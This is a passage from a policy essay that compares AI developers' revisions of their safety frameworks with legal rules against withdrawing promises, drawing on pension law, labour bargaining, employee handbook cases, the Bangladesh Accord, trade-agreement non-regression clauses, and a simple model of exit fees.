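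The meaning of "accrued" is less clear for a safety framework. Heinz had earned his pension by working under the old terms, whereas the public does nothing to earn a safeguard. One could perhaps treat the safeguards on models already released as accrued, so that a developer could promise less for future models but could not lower protection on existing ones. This would give users and governments some certainty, but it would do little about the most dangerous models, which developers probably have not built yet.

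### Notice of cuts to future benefits

ERISA is more lenient about benefits that employees have not yet earned. Under section 204(h), an employer that amends its plan to significantly reduce the rate at which these benefits build up must notify the affected employees, their unions and any other employers that pay into the plan. It must do so within a reasonable time before the cut takes effect. The notice must be clear enough for the average participant to understand and contain enough information to show what the amendment will do.

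If an employer's failure to give notice is egregious, meaning that it deliberately withholds the notice or fails to give most people most of the information, affected employees are entitled to the old benefits or the new ones, whichever are greater. An employer that hid the cut from $50 to $30 would have to keep paying at the old rate, so the employee in the example would get $1,000 a month instead of $800.

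This resembles Zhu's proposed enumeration duty, with a strong remedy added. If this remedy applied to safety frameworks, a developer that concealed a weakening of its framework would remain bound by the stricter version. The notice standard would also catch many changes that Zhu coded as partially announced, such as Microsoft's move to less frequent discussions of its framework.

But notice is less useful to the public than to employees. An employee who learns that future pension benefits will shrink can save more, look for another job or ask the union to object. A member of the public who learns that a developer has loosened its security standard can do very little about it, so the notice helps mainly if a regulator, journalist or large customer acts on it.

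### Health benefits and the power to amend

Congress did not extend the anti-cutback rule to health benefits. Curtiss-Wright, a manufacturer, had voluntarily provided health cover for retired workers from its plant in Wood-Ridge, New Jersey. In 1983 it issued a new summary of the plan, saying that retirees would lose their cover if the plant they had worked at closed. Later that year it announced that Wood-Ridge would close, and an executive wrote to the retirees that their benefits were ending.

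The trial court rejected the retirees' argument that the company had promised them cover for life, but accepted a procedural one. ERISA requires every plan to contain a procedure for amending it, and the Curtiss-Wright plan provided only that "the Company" could do so. The court found this inadequate and ordered the company to pay about $2.7 million in back benefits, and the Third Circuit agreed.

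The Supreme Court reversed the decision. In *Curtiss-Wright Corp. v. Schoonejongen*, Justice O'Connor (1995) wrote that employers are generally free to change or end health plans "for any reason at any time". The retirees could complain only that the company had not followed its own procedure for amending the plan. The Court held that naming "the Company" as the party that could amend the plan was specific enough to count as a procedure. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether anyone with the necessary authority had approved the new text.

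That question was open partly because the two main drafters of the text didn't think they were changing anything. They testified that they had only clarified the plan, though the trial court found that they had altered it significantly. AI developers also tend to describe their revisions as minor, as Anthropic did when it stopped promising that its security standard would protect against sophisticated insiders. A rule that only made developers follow their own amendment procedures would at least force someone senior to approve such edits, but developers would still decide the content of their frameworks.

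The same employers provide pensions and health cover under the same statute, but employees can hold their employer only to the pension. Congress chose to treat the two differently, and that choice doesn't show that employees rely less on health cover. Congress might have had reason to be careful about making promises binding, since employers' later retreat from traditional pensions may be a sign that they avoid promises they cannot withdraw.

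### The duty to bargain before a change

If American workers have a union, their employer must bargain with it over wages, hours and other working conditions. Justice Brennan (1962), in *National Labor Relations Board v. Katz et al*, explained what this means for an employer that wants to change those conditions during negotiations.

The employer was a steel fabricator whose technical staff had recently chosen a union. Talks began in August 1956 and ended without agreement the following May. During the talks, the company made three changes without consulting the union. It gave merit raises to 20 of about 50 employees, changed the sick-leave plan, and introduced automatic wage increases. The Supreme Court held all three unlawful, even if the company was otherwise bargaining in good faith, because changing a condition under negotiation has much the same effect as refusing to discuss it.

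The sick-leave change is the most instructive for safety frameworks because it made one term worse and another better. The company cut paid sick leave from ten days a year to five, but doubled the number of unused days that employees could carry over, from five to ten. Some employees might have preferred the new plan. The court did not need to decide whether it was better or worse, because acting alone was enough to break the company's duty. The wage increases were also unlawful, even though they were more generous than anything the company had offered the union.

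The duty thus freezes existing conditions, good or bad. A similar rule for AI would avoid the need to compare an old safety framework with a new one, but it could delay improvements. If OpenAI had needed to negotiate with an outside body before tightening security around Astra, it might have acted later. The rule would therefore need an exception for urgent safeguards.

The freeze lasts until the two sides agree or reach an impasse, when further talks would be futile. After an impasse, the employer may introduce terms it has already offered the union, but not better ones. A union can therefore delay a cut, and perhaps obtain something in exchange, but cannot block it indefinitely.

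Enforcement begins when someone files a charge, as the union did here. The General Counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) then issued a complaint, the board ruled on it, and the courts reviewed the ruling. The union had only six months to file and missed the deadline for 34 merit raises from October 1956, so the court did not count them as separate violations. A similar deadline would help developers that revise their frameworks quietly, unless the period began when outsiders could have noticed the change.

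#### How the board has changed the rule

*Katz* is still the law, but the NLRB decides how to apply it, and the board's members change with the presidency. Employers commonly argue that a change continued past practice, or that the union gave up its right to bargain when it signed a contract. The board has repeatedly made these defences easier and then harder to use.

| Year | Decision | Effect |
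| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | *Raytheon* | Easier to justify a change as past practice |
| 2019 | *MV Transportation* | Easier to argue that the union's contract already allowed the change |
| 2023 | *Wendt* and *Tecnocap* | Harder to justify a change as past practice |
| 2024 | *Endurance* | The union must have given up its right clearly and unmistakably |

The NLRB explained its last two shifts in *Board Revises Standard on Employers Duty to Bargain Before Changing Terms* (2023) and *Board Returns to 'Clear and Unmistakable Waiver' Standard*. The law firm Jackson Lewis warned that *Endurance* could be hard to enforce because it conflicts with the standards of several federal appeals courts.

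The rules may soon loosen again. In an August 2026 memo, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, General Counsel Crystal Carey listed the precedents she wants the board to revisit. She has asked the board to overrule *Endurance*, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026). Dinsmore's *NLRB's General Counsel Highlights Current and Anticipated Precedential Challenges* reports that she also intends to challenge *Wendt* and *Tecnocap* if a suitable case comes up. Republicans now have a 3–1 majority on the board, though existing precedents apply until the board changes them, as Jackson Lewis points out. The first precedent the new majority reversed concerned workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

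A regulator that enforced safety frameworks could be just as changeable. If it had wide discretion over which revisions to permit, a developer might only need to wait for a new administration.

### Staff handbooks

Many employees have no union or detailed contract, only a staff handbook. The employer writes it alone, revises it from time to time and may later regret a promise in it, so it is probably the closest legal parallel to an AI developer's safety framework. American state courts disagree about whether the employer can withdraw such a promise once it has become part of the employment contract.

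#### Arizona: fresh consent

ITT Cannon, a defence contractor near Phoenix, promised in its handbooks to lay off its newest workers first. In 1989 it issued a handbook that reserved the right to change any policy, and employees signed a form confirming they had received it. Four years later ITT announced that it would base layoffs on ability and performance. It then laid off six long-serving employees before colleagues with less seniority.

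The six sued, and a federal appeals court asked the Arizona Supreme Court whether an employer could change such a term by itself. In *Demasse v. ITT Corporation* (1999), Justice Feldman answered that it could not. Changing a contract requires an offer, acceptance, and consideration, meaning that each side gives something of value. ITT argued that the employees had accepted the change, and received consideration for it, by keeping their jobs. The court replied that employees would then have to resign to keep their rights, and that an employer's threat to break a promise would count as consideration for releasing the employer from it.

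The court also rejected a comparison with government agencies, which can change their rules for the future if they follow the right procedure. It held that a party to a contract has no such power just because a term has become inconvenient. Good faith and legitimate business reasons did not change the outcome for ITT.

Employers in Arizona can still easily avoid being bound by a handbook if they state clearly in it, before they hire someone, that it is not part of the contract. Most handbook terms aren't contractual anyway, because they only describe current policy. AI developers' frameworks often contain language that would support the same defence, such as OpenAI's description of its framework as "a living document".

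#### California: reasonable time and notice

In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, promised its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if it abolished their jobs. It said it would maintain this policy "so long as" no change materially affected its business plan. The company warned in 1990 that the policy might not survive, and in October 1991 it announced that it would end the policy the following April because it wanted more flexibility to compete. It offered severance pay and larger pensions instead.

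Sixty former managers sued, though all but eight had signed away their claims. Pacific Bell chose not to argue that its business plan had changed in the way the policy described, so the California Supreme Court had to decide whether the company could end the policy anyway.

In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that Pacific Bell could end its job security policy. Justice Chin's majority opinion held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits such as pensions. Most other states that had considered the question took a similar view. Chin reasoned that the promise had still been worth something because Pacific Bell had to keep it while the policy was in force. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had referred the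 question, then ruled that Pacific Bell had been entitled to end the policy.

The judges disagreed most sharply about the condition. The majority found it too vague to measure, so they treated the policy as having no fixed duration. Chief Justice George, dissenting, pointed out that when Pacific Bell made the promise, it had explained that the condition meant "a serious financial situation" and was not an "easy out". He objected that an employer could now attract staff in good times by promising them security, then cancel the promise in a downturn, just when they needed it.

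Safety frameworks raise the same problem. Anthropic dropped its implied pause by rewriting its policy, without claiming that the conditions in its escape clauses had been met. Under the California majority's approach, a vague escape clause would not stop a developer from doing this. George's approach would stop it, provided the framework was a contract.

California's Senate Bill 53 treats safety frameworks much as the *Asmus* majority treated job security. A developer must follow its framework while it is in force but may replace it. The rule in *Demasse* would give the public far more protection, but it requires the other party's consent to a change, and a safety framework has no other party who could give it.

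### The Bangladesh Accord

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Until then, Western clothing brands had relied mainly on voluntary codes of conduct and commercial auditors to keep their suppliers' factories safe. In May 2013, brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, which made the federations parties to the brands' safety promises. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

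The Accord was a five-year contract under which independent engineers would inspect the factories and publish their findings. The brands had to make their suppliers fix the hazards by set deadlines, help make the repairs affordable, and stop buying from factories that refused. Disputes went first to a committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives, then to binding arbitration enforceable in national courts.

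#### Two cases and two settlements

The unions used this procedure twice, bringing cases in 2016 against two brands, whose names remained confidential, at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had neither made suppliers repair their factories on time nor helped make the repairs affordable. In 2017 the arbitrators rejected an argument that the claims should be dismissed because the unions had not completed the earlier steps.

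Both brands then settled, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a union fund to support workers in supply chains. The settlements suggest that the threat of arbitration was credible. But the arbitrators never ruled on whether the brands had broken the contract, so later complainants have no decision to rely on about what the main duties require.

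#### Inspections and renewal

Engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories under the first Accord. By the time it expired in 2018, suppliers had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the initial inspections, according to the Accord's own figures, although many had missed their deadlines. It is hard to say how much arbitration contributed, because a separate group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, ran its own inspections and also reported high rates of repair. Unions were not parties to that scheme and could not take its members to arbitration in the same way.

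The brands were free to leave when the contract expired. Most signed a new one in 2018, but the Bangladeshi government and factory owners wanted control over inspections. A court case also threatened to close the Accord's office in Dhaka. In 2020 the inspections passed to a new council, on which factory owners sit alongside brands and unions. Labour groups feared that the council would be less independent.

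The brands' own commitments nearly lapsed in 2021. After a three-month extension, brands and unions agreed on an International Accord, which kept binding arbitration and allowed the programme to expand to other countries, starting with Pakistan. In 2023 they signed a new three-year version that provides for an automatic three-year extension. The commitments have lasted through several renewals only because the unions renegotiated them each time.

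### Who could hold a developer's promise

Employees are identifiable, and they have usually given work in return for what the employer promised. The public protected by a safety framework is not a party to it and has not paid for it. For example, someone who might die in a pandemic that a terrorist started with the help of an AI model has no contract with the model's developer and may never have heard of the company.

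Such a person would also struggle to prove a loss. Heinz could point to the monthly payments that stopped, but when a developer shrinks the safety margin in its tests, the risk to any one person rises by a tiny and disputed amount. By the time the harm is obvious, a court can no longer prevent it.

A few groups have a closer relationship with developers and could hold the promise on the public's behalf, though each has drawbacks.

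| Possible holder | How it could hold the promise | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large customers | A contract that requires the developer to keep to a particular version of its framework | They may prefer a cheaper or less restricted model, and can waive the term |
| Employees | An employment contract that includes the framework | The developer can disclaim it, and staff may risk their careers by suing |
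| A government | A purchasing contract or a statute | A new administration may stop enforcing it |
| An independent body | An agreement with several developers, backed by inspections and arbitration | Developers have to agree to sign |

To enforce a developer's safety commitments, employees would have to show that the company made those promises to them. They are the most obvious claimants, because some presumably joined partly for the commitments, but a promise to test models for dangerous capabilities looks less like a term of employment than a promise about layoffs does. Employees might have a stronger claim over commitments that affect them directly, such as protection for staff who report safety concerns.

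The independent body is closest to the Bangladesh model, in which brands made their promise to unions on behalf of millions of workers who had not signed anything. An agreement among several developers would also ease the collective-action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its implied commitment to pause, since each developer would know that the others had accepted the same obligations. However, AI safeguards have no code as settled as the building codes that engineers use to check fire doors. The brands also signed in the weeks after a disaster, under intense public pressure.

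## Treaty disputes: clauses against lowering labour and environmental protection

The people who benefit from a trade agreement's labour and environmental terms are not parties to it, just as the public is not a party to a safety framework. Governments make these promises to each other, and usually only a government can enforce them. Many agreements contain a non-regression clause, in which each state promises not to lower its labour or environmental protection for commercial advantage. States have signed such clauses since 1992, but no panel seems to have ruled that a state broke one. Most of the evidence comes from disputes about related duties, such as enforcing existing labour law.

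### What the clauses prohibit

Under the original clause, in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), a government "should not" relax environmental measures to attract or keep an investor. Mitchell and Munro describe how later US agreements changed "should" to "shall" and allowed trade penalties for violations. The first clause about trade, in a 2000 US agreement with Jordan, only required each side to "strive to ensure" that it did not relax its environmental laws to encourage trade. By 2023, 109 states had accepted a clause covering trade.

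Agreements differ on how the weakening must be connected to trade or investment. The EU's agreement with New Zealand forbids weakening protection "in order to encourage trade or investment", which suggests that the weakening must have that purpose. Its agreement with the UK forbids weakening protection "in a manner affecting trade or investment", so an effect on either is enough. Clauses on failure to enforce existing law often require the failure to be part of a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction", which excludes isolated lapses.

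Proving the connection can be difficult even when the weakening is obvious. Mitchell and Munro compare Ontario, which repealed its emissions trading law and said this would help businesses grow, with Spain, which cut its support for renewable energy during an economic crisis. Spain may also have hoped to encourage investment eventually, but only by first repairing its public finances. A test of purpose is easiest to apply when a government has stated its purpose. If AI law contained a similar test, a developer could make a violation harder to prove by not mentioning its rivals when explaining a revision.

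Trade agreements also make it unlawful to lower protection when the aim is to gain an advantage over rivals, whereas the competitor clauses in safety frameworks treat competition as a reason to allow it.

### The United States against Guatemala

In 2008, American and Guatemalan unions complained to the US government that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws. Guatemala had promised to enforce them in CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. The United States requested an arbitral panel under the agreement in August 2011, and the panel issued its report, *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017), almost six years later.

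Much of the delay came from negotiation. The two governments suspended the case in November 2012, as soon as the panel was in place, and signed an enforcement plan the following April. According to *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*, published by the labour rights group ILRF, Guatemala failed to carry out key parts of the plan, and the United States restarted the case in September 2014. The panellist Guatemala had chosen then resigned in November 2015, after the hearing.

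#### What "affecting trade" meant

The United States had to show that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour laws effectively, through a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction, and in a manner affecting trade. Guatemala argued that a failure affected trade only if it changed prices or trade flows. The United States argued that changing the conditions of competition was enough.

The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel rejected Guatemala's interpretation. An employer that saves money by ignoring labour law may keep the savings as profit instead of lowering its prices, and exchange rates or the cost of materials may hide any price change. The employer also holds most of the relevant data, which the panel had no power to demand.

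The panel instead asked whether the failure gave "some competitive advantage" to an employer engaged in trade between the parties. The United States did not have to prove that Guatemala intended the advantage or calculate its size, and could rely on the likely consequences of the failure. But the panel warned that some failures would be "too brief, too localized or too small" to confer an advantage.

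The panel also sided with the United States on the burden of proof. CAFTA-DR excuses a government that has made a reasonable decision about how to use its enforcement resources. Guatemala wanted the United States to prove that this excuse did not apply. The panel held that the burden was Guatemala's, because a foreign government would rarely have access to the evidence.

#### Why the United States still lost

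The panel concluded that Guatemala had failed to secure compliance with court orders concerning 74 workers at eight worksites (reproduced in *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report*, 2017). Courts had ordered the employers, including shipping companies and garment manufacturers, to reinstate and compensate workers they had unlawfully dismissed in connection with union organising or similar disputes.

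However, the panel found a competitive advantage at only one of the eight employers, the garment manufacturer Avandia, and a single case did not amount to a recurring course of inaction. The United States had also not proved enough failures in its claim about labour inspections. The panel refused to consider other claims, including one about registering unions, because the United States had left them out of its request for a panel.

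*Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (2021) describes the panel's interpretation of "affecting trade" as relatively narrow and notes that many other agreements use similar language. But the definition seems fairly generous to complainants. It was harder to meet the requirements to connect each failure to an advantage for a particular employer and then find enough such failures to make a pattern.

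The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, addressed this problem in its labour chapter by requiring panels to presume that a failure affects trade or investment unless the accused government proves otherwise. Mitchell and Munro report that changes to make labour and environmental cases easier to win were a key concession to Democrats in the US Congress.

### The European Union against Korea

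The EU began its case against South Korea in December 2018, and a panel of three experts reported in January 2021. *And So It Begins* describes the panel's report as the first to find that an EU trade partner had violated the sustainable development duties in its agreement.

The EU did not have to prove that Korea's conduct affected trade. Korea had promised to respect freedom of association in its laws and practices. Korea argued that the panel could consider only labour matters connected with trade, but the panel held that the promise applied to Korean labour law generally. *Adjudicating Sustainability Standards under FTAs* contrasts this approach with the one in the Guatemala case.

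The panel found that Korea had broken its promise in three ways. Korean law excluded some self-employed people from its definition of a worker. It denied union status to organisations that admitted anyone outside that definition, including some people who had lost their jobs. It also required unions to choose their officials from among their members. The panel rejected a further EU claim about the procedure for certifying unions.

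The EU also lost its claim about ratification. Korea had ratified only four of the eight conventions that the International Labour Organization (ILO) then treated as fundamental. In the trade agreement, it had promised "continued and sustained efforts" towards ratifying the rest. The panel read this as a duty to make an effort, with no deadline for ratification, and held that Korea had done enough.

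Safety frameworks contain many promises of this kind. A developer that replaces "will" with "aim to" might still have to show that it tried, but it could probably satisfy a court with much less than the original commitment required.

The panel could only make recommendations. *When Internal Politics Meet External Duties* notes that under the EU's older sustainability chapters there was no follow-up on compliance. Korea nevertheless changed its union law and ratified three of the four remaining conventions in April 2021. The case probably added pressure, but it was not the only cause, because the Korean government had been pursuing both reforms before the ruling.

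### Testing the non-regression clause itself

The United States accused Guatemala of failing to enforce its existing laws, and the EU accused Korea of failing to meet a standard it had promised to respect. Neither dispute was about a non-regression clause, so neither complainant needed to prove that the law had become weaker.

Mitchell and Munro found that, by January 2023, no state had based a claim directly on a trade-related non-regression clause. One such clause had come up indirectly when the EU challenged Ukraine's ban on timber exports. The EU argued that Ukraine could use a less restrictive measure. Ukraine replied that this would mean relaxing its environmental protection to encourage trade, which the agreement prohibited. The panel accepted that the clause could help interpret the agreement but decided the issue on other grounds.

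A non-regression clause may soon face a direct test. On 29 September 2026 the Dutch environmental group Both ENDS filed a complaint against New Zealand with the European Commission. News Wire's *EU climate complaint against New Zealand trade deal* (2026) reports that the complaint relies partly on the trade deal's non-regression clause and that New Zealand denies any breach. A month earlier, New Zealand had amended its climate law to bar tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) for the climate effects of emissions. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Revival of Environmental Justice* (2026), the amendment interfered with a pending lawsuit.

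Both ENDS can ask the Commission to investigate but cannot take New Zealand to a panel itself. If the EU brought a case, it would have to show that New Zealand had weakened its law "in order to encourage trade or investment". New Zealand could accept that it removed a legal remedy but argue that it did so for another reason, such as leaving climate policy to Parliament.

### Enforcement against single factories

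The USMCA also introduced the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, which deals with one workplace at a time. *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* (Bown and Claussen, 2024) describes it as a new institution aimed at the labour rights of Mexican workers. The mechanism covers the right to form unions and bargain collectively, whether or not the government has lowered its standards, so it is not a non-regression rule. It has, however, produced far more cases than any of the clauses above.

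#### How a case runs

Polygroup Industrias makes plastic goods, Christmas decorations and portable swimming pools in Chihuahua. On 20 October 2026 a Mexican union and eleven of its workers petitioned the US government, alleging that the company had interfered in union activities and threatened to dismiss workers for taking part. El Economista's *EU activa el Mecanismo Laboral de Respuesta Rápida del T-MEC contra Polygroup* (2026) sets out the next steps:

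- A US government committee had 30 days to decide whether there was sufficient, credible evidence that the factory had denied workers' rights. It decided that there was.
- On 19 November the United States asked Mexico to review the case. It also suspended the final settlement of customs duties on the factory's goods, so importers might have to pay more later.
- Mexico had 10 days to decide whether to investigate and, if it agreed, 45 days from the US request to finish.

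If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments can agree on a plan to fix it. If they disagree, a panel can decide. *Consequences of Non-Compliance of Labor Provisions* (2022) lists the possible measures, which include withdrawing the factory's preferential tariffs, barring its goods from the country and imposing other penalties.

The United States does not have to prove an effect on trade. The factory only has to belong to a covered sector and make goods that are traded between the countries or compete with traded goods. The Guatemala panel had refused to apply such a test under CAFTA-DR, because that agreement's wording required proof of an effect.

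#### How many cases, and how fast

Mexico and the United States opened only a few cases at first, but the number rose sharply in 2023. El Economista's *Mecanismo Laboral del T-MEC triplica sus tiempos y acumula récord histórico* (2026) gives these figures up to September 2026:

| Year of filing | Cases | Days to closure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2 | 62 and 133 |
| 2022 | 3 | 6 to 87 |
| 2023 | 13 | 35 to 371 |
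| 2024 | 11 | Up to 580 |
| 2025 | 14 | Up to 353 |
| 2026, to September | 5 | None closed |

Several cases from 2025 were still open, so the lower maximum for that year doesn't mean that cases became faster. By 19 November 2026 the total had reached 54.

La Capital's *STPS defiende avances del T-MEC y rechaza interpretación de casos* (2026) reports the Mexican labour ministry's own figures for the first 52 cases. By 12 November the authorities had closed 33. Mexico had completed 49 investigations and found no sign of a violation in 14, so a complaint under the mechanism does not always lead to a penalty.

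The mechanism has also remained in use after a change of US president. Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026) counted 20 cases between January 2025 and 28 October 2026. Protecting Mexican unions can also help American manufacturers that compete with Mexican factories, which may be why administrations with very different labour policies have used the mechanism.

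#### What workers received

In an early case described by the US trade representative's office (USTR, 2024), a factory paid at least 154 dismissed workers at least nine months' wages each in severance and back pay. The back pay alone came to more than $600,000. The company also agreed to let its workers choose their union without coercion.

El Economista's *Concluye plan de reparación en 4 de 52 casos del T-MEC* (2026) found that the ministry had reported completing repair plans in only four of 52 cases. In all four, employers had to promise neutrality between unions, train managers, install anonymous complaint boxes, and make severance or back payments. The ministry objected to measuring success by this number, because some investigations find no violation and others end in different kinds of agreement. The objection seems fair, but outsiders still have no simple measure of how often workers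 got what they were entitled to.

One of the four repair plans shows how much pressure the mechanism can exert. At Corporación de Occidente, in Jalisco, the ministry found no evidence that the company had intimidated workers or dismissed them for union activity. But after talks between the governments, the company offered to rehire seven people and to reinstate or compensate five. The investigation may have missed something, or the company may have settled because a dispute with its main export market would have cost more.

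#### Complaints from both sides

Employers object to this pressure. Juan Carlos de la Vega, a lawyer who represents them, said companies may not receive a copy of the complaint if the union asks for confidentiality, and officials treat a video or screenshot taken out of context as conclusive. According to El Economista's *Patrones y sindicatos urgen una revisión trilateral para el Mecanismo Laboral* (2026), he wants a Mexican labour agency to consider every case before it becomes international. Some union leaders at the same event also wanted stricter rules of evidence.

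De la Vega also complained that the mechanism is one-sided. Mexico can use it against an American workplace only if the employer is already subject to an enforced order of the National Labor Relations Board, so in practice it applies almost entirely to workplaces in Mexico.

In Trade Justice Network's *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (2026), other unions complain of flawed investigations and slow panels. They want the mechanism to apply fully to the United States and Canada and to cover more rights, including a safe workplace and freedom from forced labour.

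The three USMCA governments do not appear to have decided whether to keep, change or abolish the labour mechanism. The United States declined to renew the agreement in July 2026, but Law360's *US Not Renewing USMCA, But Deal Still In Force For Now* reports that it remains in force while the three countries negotiate. Unless they renew it, they will review it every year until it expires in 2036. *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review* (Neuffer, 2026) reports that the US trade representative began the next stage of the review in October by asking for public comments.

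### The EU–UK agreement and rebalancing

When the UK left the EU, the EU worried that the UK might lower its standards to undercut European companies. Their December 2020 trade agreement therefore forbids either side from weakening its labour, social, environmental or climate protection below the level in force at the end of 2020 in a way that affects trade or investment. Unlike the EU's older sustainability chapters, it allows trade remedies if a panel finds a breach and the losing side does not comply.

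The baseline is fixed, so a government may raise its standards after 2020 and later lower them again, but not below the 2020 level. This weakens the protection for new standards but makes it safer to experiment with them. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer try a stricter safeguard without having to keep it forever.

The agreement deals with later differences through a separate "rebalancing" procedure. If significant divergence between the two sides' standards or subsidies has a material impact on trade or investment, the disadvantaged side may take proportionate countermeasures, such as tariffs. That side needs reliable evidence of the impact, and the other side can ask an arbitration tribunal to review the measures before they take effect. The procedure does not require either side to have lowered a standard, so the EU could invoke it if it raised its own standards and the UK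 did not follow.

Neither the EU nor the UK seems to have used rebalancing or taken a non-regression claim to a panel. Mitchell and Munro cite reports that the EU considered a claim when the UK weakened its sewage rules. The lack of cases could mean that the clauses deter governments from lowering standards, or that a case seems too hard to prove to justify straining diplomatic relations.

The UK and EU have since chosen closer alignment in some fields. Peers (2026) explains in *The 'Goldilocks' reset of UK/EU relations* that agreements reached in November would reintroduce "dynamic alignment", under which the level required of the UK changes with EU law instead of staying where it was in 2020.

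### When a new minimum becomes an excuse

A government can also use a new international standard as a reason to lower a stricter national one. Many EU labour directives try to prevent this. The 1999 directive on fixed-term work provides that implementing it "shall not constitute valid grounds for reducing the general level of protection" for workers in that field.

The European Court of Justice interpreted this non-regression clause narrowly in *Mangold* (2005). Germany had let employers hire people aged 58 or over on fixed-term contracts without giving a reason, and then temporarily lowered the age to 52. Werner Mangold, whom a lawyer had hired on such a contract at 56, challenged it. The court found no breach of the clause, because Germany had changed the age to encourage employment and not to implement the directive. Mangold won on the ground of age discrimination instead.

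In *Angelidaki* (2009), local government workers in Crete argued that new Greek rules on fixed-term work protected them less than an older law did. The court confirmed that the clause also covered changes a country made after first implementing the directive. But the clause prohibited a reduction only if it was connected with the implementation and affected the general level of protection. A loss for a small group of workers, or one that other improvements offset, might not count. The workers could not use the clause itself to have a conflicting national law set aside, although national courts had to interpret their law consistently with the clause as far as possible.

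Article 19(8) of the ILO's constitution serves a similar purpose by providing that adopting or ratifying a labour convention does not affect any law, award, custom or agreement that gives workers better conditions. For example, a country that already grants four weeks of paid leave cannot use a convention requiring three to justify removing the fourth. Article 19(8) does not stop the country from removing that week for other reasons.

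These provisions would address the risk that AI developers will reduce their voluntary commitments to match new legal minimums. Microsoft, for example, cited "regulatory obligations" when it made its framework discussions less frequent. Under a clause like the directive's, that would not be a valid reason. But *Mangold* suggests that Microsoft could avoid the clause by giving a reason unrelated to regulation, such as saving staff time.

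### Proof, delay and pressure on one company

The treaty record suggests that a rule for AI should not require challengers to prove that a weaker safety framework increased the risk of catastrophe. That would be harder than proving the competitive advantage in Guatemala, since catastrophes are rare and the developer holds most of the evidence. A better rule would treat certain changes, such as deleting a required test, as weakenings in themselves. The developer could then try to prove that it had replaced the test with something equally protective. The Guatemala panel's reason for making the government prove its excuse also applies to AI developers, because outsiders cannot see how a developer made its decision.

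Speed matters even more for AI than for labour law. The Guatemala dispute took nine years from complaint to ruling. At that pace, a complaint filed when Anthropic published its first framework, in September 2023, would be decided in 2032. The slowest completed rapid-response case took 580 days, longer than any version of Anthropic's policy has remained in force before a revision. A regulator would therefore need to review changes before they took effect, or be able to suspend them during a dispute.

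The customs measure in the rapid-response mechanism is a useful precedent because it puts pressure on the company at the start of a dispute, before the facts are settled. For AI, the equivalent might be a temporary hold on a model's release, or on government purchases of it, while an independent body checks whether the developer has weakened the relevant safeguards. The hold would need a short deadline and a way for the developer to see and answer the evidence. Otherwise it would draw the same complaints that Mexican employers have made. Its reach would also be limited, because a developer can use a dangerous model internally without selling it, whereas a factory that exports to the United States has to go through American customs.

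## Theory and statistics: whether locked promises discourage promising

An anti-regression rule could work as intended and still leave the public worse protected. Developers decide most of what goes into their frameworks, so a company that can never withdraw a promise may make fewer promises, or vaguer ones. This chilling effect is the most serious objection to holding developers to what they have written. Economic theory partly supports the objection, but also explains why a company might want to be bound by such a rule. The statistics are harder to interpret, because nobody can observe the promises that companies decided not to make.

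### A promise with an uncertain cost

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise that it will hold back any model that fails a certain safety test. The promise immediately improves its reputation, which is worth 5. Keeping the promise will reduce its payoff by either 2 or 10, with equal probability, so by 6 on average. The developer finds out which only after it has promised.

| Rule | Expected gain from promising | Does it promise? | Does it keep the promise? |
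| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free revision | 5 | Yes | Never |
| Full lock | 5 − 6 = −1 | No | There is no promise to keep |
| Leaving costs 3 | 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5 | Yes | Only when keeping it costs 2 |

In the third row, the developer keeps the promise if doing so costs 2 and pays the exit fee of 3 if it costs 10. Each happens half the time, so the developer expects to spend 1 on keeping the promise and 1.5 on leaving. The public gets no protection under free revision or the full lock, but under the exit fee the developer keeps the promise half the time.

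Any fee between 2 and 8 produces the same behaviour as a fee of 3. Below 2, the developer would always rather leave, and above 8, it would not promise in the first place. A regulator would not know the real figures, but it could set a fee well above or below the ideal and still do better than with either extreme.

A full lock would also discourage the developer less if it applied to rivals too. Holding back a model is expensive partly because customers can switch to rivals. If rivals had to keep the same promise, the higher cost might fall from 10 to 6. The average cost would then be 4, and the developer would expect to gain 5 − 4 = 1 even under a full lock. It would therefore make the promise and have to keep it every time.

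A serious weakness of the exit fee is that it protects the public only when the promise is cheap to keep. With AI, the promise may be expensive to keep when breaking it would be dangerous. A developer loses most by holding back a model when the model is far more capable than anything its competitors sell. The fee would have to exceed 10 to make the developer keep its promise in that case, and the developer would refuse to promise on those terms. A public floor could solve this problem because it does not depend on the developer's consent. A larger reward could also solve it. If a government bought only from developers that accepted the lock, and this raised the value of the promise from 5 to 7, the developer would expect to gain 1 by promising.

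#### If the audience is sceptical

So far the developer has earned 5 for any promise, even one it will obviously break. Suppose instead that customers, journalists and officials work out how likely the developer is to keep its word, and reward it in proportion. Under free revision they expect it to break the promise, so they give it nothing. With an exit fee of 3, they expect it to keep the promise half the time, so they give it 2.5. The developer's expected gain is then 2.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 0, so it has no reason to promise.

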